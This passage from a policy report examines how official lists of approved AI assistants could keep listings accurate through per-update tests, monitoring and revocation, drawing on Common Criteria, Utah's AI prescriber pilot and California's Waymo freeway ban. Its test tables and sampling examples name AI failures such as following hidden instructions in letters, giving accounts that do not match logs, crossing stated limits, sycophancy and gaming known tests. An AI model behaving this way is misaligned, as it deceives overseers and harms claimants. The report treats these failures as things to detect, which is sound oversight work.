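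Still, the calculation shows why a list's operators can't judge each update only by whether it is probably harmless. Even if a vendor were right to call each of the 26 updates low-risk, agencies relying on an annual assessment would quite likely have a false listing by the end of the year. If quick tests after each update caught and blocked 80% of the harmful ones, the risk per update would fall to 0.4%, and the chance that the listing stayed true all year would rise to 90%.

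### Letting measured behaviour decide

A list could require the same tests after every change, regardless of what the vendor calls it. The vendor would run them on the complete system, with its prompt, filters and tools, before releasing the update to agencies. The results would decide what happens next, as in the FDA's plans. With invented thresholds, the rule for the benefits assistant might look like this:

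| Measured behaviour | Listed result | Release normally | Release with limits and notify agencies | Block and reassess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows hidden instructions in letters | 2% | Up to 3% | Above 3%, up to 5% | Above 5% |
| Account of its work doesn't match the log | 4% | Up to 6% | Above 6%, up to 8% | Above 8% |
| Crosses a stated limit | 3% | Up to 4% | Above 4%, up to 6% | Above 6% |
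| Stop control fails | 0 of 300 | No failures | Not allowed | Any failure |

The middle column resembles Ferrario and Hatherley's proposal for changes that a regulator would allow but users need to know about. They would disclose an update only when it passes a set threshold, because caseworkers who got a notice for every change would soon stop reading the notices. Each group of users would get information suited to it.

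The tests have to be large enough to distinguish a real rise in the failure rate from chance. Suppose the vendor runs 1,000 letters after each update and treats more than 30 failures as an alarm. If the true failure rate is still 2%, a false alarm occurs about 1.3% of the time. The test detects a rise to 4% about 94% of the time, but a rise to 3% only about 45% of the time. Over 26 updates, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 28% even if the assistant's failure rate never changes, so the vendor should be allowed to repeat a failed test once on a larger set of new letters.

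The vendor also has to compare each new version with the listed one, as developers do with the certified version under Common Criteria. If the rule only limited the rise since the previous version to one percentage point, a vendor could add half a point with every update and go from 2% to 15% in a year without breaking the rule. If each version is compared with the listed 2%, the third such update would exceed the 3% threshold.

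Some changes should lead to a new assessment whatever the system scores on the existing tests. If the vendor adds a tool that can change bank details, those tests contain no attempts to misuse it, so a perfect score would be no evidence that the tool is safe. The same applies to a new language, a new group of users or permission to act without a caseworker's approval.

This rule's weakness is that only tested behaviour can trigger it. The table above has no row for flattery, so an update like GPT-4o's could pass every test and reach claimants without a new assessment. Adding that row now would be easy, but the next failure may be one that nobody has thought to measure. Vendors could also train their systems on the tests if they knew the questions.

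A list can reduce this problem but not solve it. The assessor could keep part of the test set secret and replace some of it regularly. It could also repeat a random share of the vendor's tests, as the staff in Gujarat did with pollution measurements. After the sycophancy failure, OpenAI committed to letting testers' impressions block a release even when the measurements look good, and an official list could let the assessor's testers do the same. Anthropic promised broader tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and gradual releases for changes that might make the assistant less capable.

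A gradual release is useful for an agency too. A benefits office could give each update to 20 caseworkers for a week before the other 2,000 get it, and keep the old version ready in case the first group reports something strange. This only works if the provider lets the agency refuse or delay an update, and none of the four rules guarantees that for a hosted AI assistant.

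## Watching listed systems and removing those that fail

An update can pass every test before release and still have a fault that shows up only when caseworkers use it. An approved list therefore needs someone to watch listed systems and someone with the power to remove those that fail. Common Criteria has a poor record on both. Most known flaws in certified products became public after certification, and few certificates seem to have ended early because of them.

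### Flaws in certified products

No official source shows which certified products have known vulnerabilities. To find out, Janovsky and colleagues wrote a program that compares Common Criteria certificates with the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws that NIST maintains. Each entry in the catalogue identifies the vendor, product and version that a flaw affects. The program accepts a match only if:

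- the vendor is the same in both records;
- the main version numbers agree, so a certificate for version 5.1.2 can match an entry for version 5.1;
- the product's name closely resembles the title of the certificate, allowing for differences in word order and small differences in spelling.

Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 randomly chosen certificates by hand and found that 89% of the program's matches were correct.

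| | Active certificates | Archived certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,631 | 3,725 |
| With at least one matched vulnerability | 88 (5.4%) | 274 (7.4%) |

These 362 certificates had 3,114 matched vulnerabilities in total. About 59% became public after the certification date, so the evaluators could not have found them by searching public sources. The other 41% were already public. The vendor may have fixed some of these before the evaluation, or they may have been in parts of the product that the evaluation left out, but the program can't detect either case.

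Janovsky and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds. Many flaws never get into the catalogue, and the program matched only 13% of certificates to a product record. Smartcards make up about a third of certified products, but the study found just two distinct vulnerabilities among them because their makers rarely report flaws to the catalogue.

Some errors push the counts up instead. About one match in ten is wrong, and the program also counts flaws outside the part of the product that the laboratory examined. That part can be small. The evaluation of one network camera assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to its local network, so the laboratory probably didn't test the camera's network connection. The missing flaws probably outweigh these errors, but nobody knows by how much. An AI list would have the same problem if nobody had to report failures, because a system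 with no recorded incidents could be either safe or poorly watched.

### Whether stricter evaluation helped

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products with stricter evaluations had fewer or less severe flaws. They left out smartcards and counted only flaws that became public while the certificate was valid. The table shows rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative number means that products with stricter evaluations tended to have fewer or less severe flaws, and a number near zero means no clear pattern.

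| Aspect of the evaluation | Number of flaws | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |

The assurance level had almost no relationship with the number of flaws and a modest one with their severity. The correlation with severity was −0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in how products rank.

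Even that link doesn't show that certification made products safer. Every product in the data was certified, so the study can't compare them with uncertified ones. Vendors with careful engineers may choose higher certification levels, and simple products may be easier to evaluate strictly and less likely to fail badly. An AI list could get better evidence by giving a randomly chosen half of its applicants a deeper test, then comparing later incidents among the systems it lists from each half.

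### ROCA and Estonia's late warning

The ROCA flaw, which researchers made public in 2017, shows how hard it can be to find every affected product. Chips made by the German company Infineon generated some RSA keys, the pairs of numbers behind many digital signatures, in a predictable way. An attacker could calculate the private key from the public one and then sign documents as the key's owner. Evaluators had certified some of these chips at high assurance levels, and Patel notes that the evaluations claimed resistance even to highly capable attackers. Vashek Matyas and Petr Svenda, who worked on the certificate study, said in a March 2026 presentation that the flaw affected more than a billion devices and over 50 certified products.

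Estonia used vulnerable chips in its national identity cards, which citizens also use to vote online. On 20 June 2017, an Austrian health-technology provider sent an incident memo to all EU member states. The memo named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's cards contained a different certified chip with the same faulty software library, so the government didn't realise from the memo that its cards were affected. It learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections.

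Janovsky and colleagues later tried to find the connection using public certificates. They traced the two products in the memo to two certified chips, and those chips to more than 100 other certificates, but Estonia's wasn't among them. They could reach it only by starting from every chip that used the faulty version of the library, which required knowing what the affected products had in common.

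Certified products often share parts. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) identified about a dozen certified components that at least 10% of all certified products rely on. Among smartcards, 62% reuse a component from another certified product. German and Dutch certifiers address part of the resulting risk by requiring the oldest certificate in a chain of reused components to be re-evaluated every 18 months.

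AI products share models in the same way. If a researcher found a hidden weakness in Qwen's weights, the list's operator would need to know which listed assistants used those weights, including any built on versions that other companies had trained further and renamed. An entry that gave only the assistant's commercial name would help the operator as little as the Austrian memo helped Estonia. Each listing should therefore name the base model and its version, even if the vendor would prefer not to advertise them.

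### How a listing stops being true

Patel describes two sources of drift after certification. The vendor releases new versions of the product, and administrators change its settings for reasonable purposes. For example, an administrator switches on an old encryption method so that an old machine can connect, or changes a setting to investigate a fault and forgets to change it back. The device keeps working, and nothing warns anyone that the certificate no longer applies.

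Nobody is responsible for watching for this. Buyers check a product's certificate when they purchase it, then treat the certificate as if it also covered the years of use that follow.

#### The patch dilemma

When a security fix is released for a certified product, the owner can install it and no longer run the certified version, or stay on the certified version and keep a flaw that attackers may already know about. Installing the fix is better for most owners, because a certificate doesn't stop an attack. But an agency that is allowed to use only certified versions could break its own rules by installing it.

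Assurance continuity, the process that extends a certificate to a changed product, is meant to solve this. Patel's objection is that it moves more slowly than attackers do. When Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products that had gained a known vulnerability since certification, they found three troubling practices:

- One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions so that users would keep it switched off.
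- One fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was certified.
- Several argued that a flaw was outside the evaluated part of the product, with the reasons in a report that the public can't read.

Patel suggests that vendors can make the dilemma less common by designing products so that security fixes change the evaluated functions as little as possible, and by telling customers which kinds of update keep the product in its certified configuration. This is harder for an AI model, because retraining it to fix one behaviour can change others.

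#### What changes when the provider runs the system

The provider of a hosted assistant runs the only deployment and updates it for everyone. The table compares a hosted assistant with a router and with an AI model that an agency downloads.

| System | Who installs the fix | What happens to the listing | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified router | Each agency | It stops applying to agencies that install the fix, until the scheme extends it | Some agencies keep the flaw |
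| Downloaded AI model | Each agency | The same | Some agencies keep the flaw, or the new weights have a different one |
| Hosted AI assistant | The provider | It stops applying to all agencies at once | A bad update reaches everyone before anyone notices |

Hosting by the provider prevents agencies from running unpatched copies for years because they forgot to update. But agencies cannot wait to see how an update performs elsewhere unless the provider offers dated versions.

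Settings still drift, and agencies cause much of that drift themselves. A benefits office might connect the assistant to a new document store, or give its account permission to approve small claims during a busy month and never withdraw it. The provider may not know about these changes, and the list's operator almost certainly won't. A newly published attack that works on the product can also make its listing false, even if neither the product nor its settings have changed.

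The agency's best protection is to keep checking what the assistant does. Suppose an update makes it give a false account of its work in 1% of cases, and the office checks its accounts of 50 randomly chosen cases a week against the log. The office has about a 40% chance of catching at least one false account in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks. If the assistant handles 20,000 cases a week, it will have given about 800 false accounts in those four weeks. If only 0.1% of its accounts are false, the chance of catching one within four weeks is just 18%. Sampling can catch common faults fairly quickly, but for rare and serious ones the office would also need automatic checks of every case, or complaints from claimants.

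### Utah's staged review of an AI prescriber

Utah has tried to build this kind of monitoring into an approval. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state's approval includes three stages of physician review. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients upload photos of their faces, and the AI maps the skin and recommends a treatment. It handles only topical treatments, and human clinicians handle the rest.

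For the first 100 patients, physicians review each recommendation before it goes to a pharmacy. For roughly the next 500, they review each prescription after the AI has issued it. Oversight then becomes less rigorous. Patients also have weekly check-ins, and those who aren't improving move to a clinician.

In the first stage, a physician can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. But 100 cases are too few to reveal rare mistakes. By the 3/n rule, if the physicians found no serious errors in 100 independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. If they found none in 600, it could still be as high as 0.5%. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the company also tested more than 10,000 cases in advance. If those cases resembled real patients, they would be much stronger evidence about rare errors than the first two stages.

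The stages are based on the number of patients, regardless of the AI's version. If Nolla replaced its model after patient 700, the earlier reviews would describe a system no longer in use. An approved list that used similar stages should return a system to the first stage after a major update.

Nolla sends monthly reports to Utah's Office of AI Policy. Zach Boyd, the office's director, says they include the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. The state therefore depends heavily on the company's own account. A random check of patient records by someone outside the company would make that account more reliable, as repeat measurements did for the pollution audits in Gujarat.

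The pilot's end date also helps the state. Nolla is operating under a temporary exception to the normal licensing rules. After a year, officials can decline to renew the exception if the evidence is weak, without having to prove that the AI is dangerous. Most listings, by contrast, stay in place until someone makes a case for removing them.

### California's bar on Waymo's freeway driving

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has shown that a regulator can quickly restrict a widely used AI system. To get a permit to deploy driverless cars, a manufacturer certifies that it meets the state's requirements and specifies the conditions in which the cars will operate, according to the DMV. The department expanded Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, when the company was already providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News'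 *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service because several cars had driven into sections closed for construction. It then filed a voluntary recall of the software in 3,871 vehicles. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* counts 13 reported incidents in April and May. By late July the cars were returning to freeways, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

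The fixes didn't prevent further incidents, which Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction covers both the company's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

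Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and describes the episodes as largely isolated. It also reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The DMV could accept that figure and still be right to act, because a low crash rate over millions of miles doesn't show that a car will stop for a closed lane.

The DMV barred only the use that had gone wrong. Waymo's cars can still carry passengers on city streets, and the company can test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. This was much milder than the department's 2023 action against Cruise, another robotaxi company. Government Fleet reports that the DMV suspended Cruise's permits after an investigation into recent incidents.

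Before it lets the cars back on freeways, the DMV now wants proof from the company that they can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has set no date for a decision. Requiring proof is sensible after a recall that didn't solve the problem. The operator of an AI list should likewise require new test results before restoring a listing. An independent assessor should run the tests, using cases the vendor hasn't seen.

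Waymo's failures were unusually easy to observe. They happened on public roads, where the DMV could learn about them from a traffic report, and a video of the highway patrol incident circulated widely. If a benefits assistant wrongly told claimants that they couldn't appeal, each mistake would happen in a separate private conversation, and most of them wouldn't know the answer was false. The operator of an AI list would need access to logs and complaints to find such mistakes.

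### Why certificates rarely end early

Under Common Criteria, the national scheme that issued a certificate can withdraw it. Janovsky and colleagues point out that the public records don't show whether a scheme withdrew a certificate or the certificate expired as planned, so it is hard to tell how often schemes withdraw them.

As a rough substitute, they looked for certificates valid for less than a year, since a vendor is unlikely to pay for such a short one on purpose. They found 43, or 0.8% of the total, and only two had a known vulnerability. They suspect that most of the 43 ended for reasons unrelated to publicly known flaws. The method misses certificates that a scheme withdrew after the first year, so 0.8% isn't the removal rate. Still, hundreds of certified products had known flaws, and there is little sign that schemes usually responded by withdrawing certificates early.

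A flaw in a certified product often shouldn't end its certificate, since a vendor can fix most flaws and removal would hurt customers who had already installed the fix. But when a certificate does end, buyers need to know why. Janovsky and colleagues recommend that schemes publish a clear reason each time, because a vendor may have an interest in delaying the news or leaving out details.

Wide use makes removal harder still. FedRAMP approved GCC High despite serious doubts because agencies already relied on it, and removing a listed product disrupts its users at least as much as refusing a new one. Shared components increase the disruption. Matyas and Svenda estimate that a flaw in the cryptographic functions of a widely used certified component would spread to about 70% of the products that depend on it. If 30 listed assistants used the same model, an official who removed it would have to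 deal with 30 vendors and all their customers at once.

The Waymo case suggests that dividing a listing into separate uses could reduce this pressure. Within a day, officials could withdraw the benefits assistant's permission to change bank details but let it keep summarising letters. If the summaries were also unreliable, officials could stop new purchases while existing users moved to something else. They might be more willing to take the first step if complete removal were the last of several.

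### Live certification

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which an AI certificate stays valid only while the assumptions behind it hold. Each certificate would record its conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers get access, and specify which changes require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it.

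How often auditors check something would depend on how quickly it changes. They would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review new releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would cover the fastest-changing parts, such as the settings and behaviour of a hosted model. A public tracker could show each company's latest audit conclusions.

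Other industries already do something similar. Organisations with information security certificates must maintain their controls and correct weaknesses, and aviation organisations must apply for an amendment when a change means they no longer meet the requirements. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may change far more often, sometimes subtly, and that nobody has agreed on how large a model change should require recertification.

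Whether the scheme is useful depends largely on what triggers a review. Suppose a provider updates an assistant every 14 days and each review takes 10 days. If every update flags the listing for review, the listing is under review 71% of the time, and agencies will learn to ignore the flag. If only one update in ten flags it, the listing is under review 7% of the time, but a harmful update may be among the other nine. The test thresholds suggested earlier for updates could also trigger reviews, though they would miss the same problems here.

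### Machine-readable revocation

A flag helps only if the agencies using the system see it. Patel suggests publishing the certified configuration in a form that software can check. Janovsky and colleagues recommend a method used on the web, where a browser can check online whether the issuer of a site's digital certificate has revoked it. An agency's software could similarly check the list every hour to confirm that an AI assistant's listing was still active. If the listing no longer allowed the assistant to change bank details, the software would automatically block the tool that does so.

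In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes that regulators issue a digitally signed certificate for one use of an AI system in one jurisdiction. The certificate would contain the permitted scope, any conditions, an expiry date, the revocation status and a hash of the evidence behind the decision. The issuer could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, drift in the model or a change in the law, and would publish the decision where regulators, insurers and users could see it.

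The signature and the hash would prove who issued the certificate and that nobody had changed the evidence since, but not that the tests were any good. The proposal also scores each system on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and approves it only if every score reaches a minimum. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so for this rule to make sense, a higher risk score would have to mean less risk. The proposal is a blueprint by one author, and it leaves the hardest task, measuring properties such as alignment, to standard tests that don't yet exist.

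These proposals need several kinds of data, and no single organisation holds all of them.

| What has to trigger a flag | Data needed | Who holds it | Does anyone do this now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to the product | Record of the weights, system prompt, filters and tools in use | Provider, or the agency for downloaded weights | Agencies can check hashes of downloaded files; hosted services have no equivalent on any government list described here |
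| A change to the settings | The agency's permissions and connections | Agency | Some vendors of ordinary certified products supply a tool that checks the configuration |
| A newly discovered flaw | Vulnerability and incident reports, and the base model of each product | Researchers, providers and agencies | sec-certs sends automatic notices about certified products |
| Worse behaviour | Repeated tests, logs and complaints | Provider, agency and assessor | Utah's monthly reports cover a small part of this |
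| A decision to suspend or remove | Current status of each listing | Operator of the list | Web certificates have this |

The sec-certs service is the closest working example of the monitoring a government list would need. It searches public certificates and vulnerability records, and notifies users when something changes for a certificate they follow. But it is a university project with no power to suspend anything. It also depends on public documents, and no public catalogue could show that a hosted assistant had become less honest overnight.

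For AI, the provider and the agency hold most of the important data. The provider wants to keep it private to protect its trade secrets and reputation, and the agency has to protect claimants' personal information. A purchasing contract could solve much of this problem by requiring the provider to report every change in a standard format and the agency to share counts of failures without the underlying letters. The list's operator would then need staff to read the reports and the authority to act on them.

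Automatic revocation also has dangers. If the status service stops responding, the agency's software must either keep trusting the assistant or shut it off. The first choice lets an attacker who can block the service keep a revoked assistant running, and the second could halt benefit payments because of a network fault. A sensible compromise would be to immediately block tools that move money and keep low-risk functions running for a day. The office also needs enough trained staff to read letters themselves for a while, or its managers will press the list's operator to restore the assistant before anyone has fixed it.
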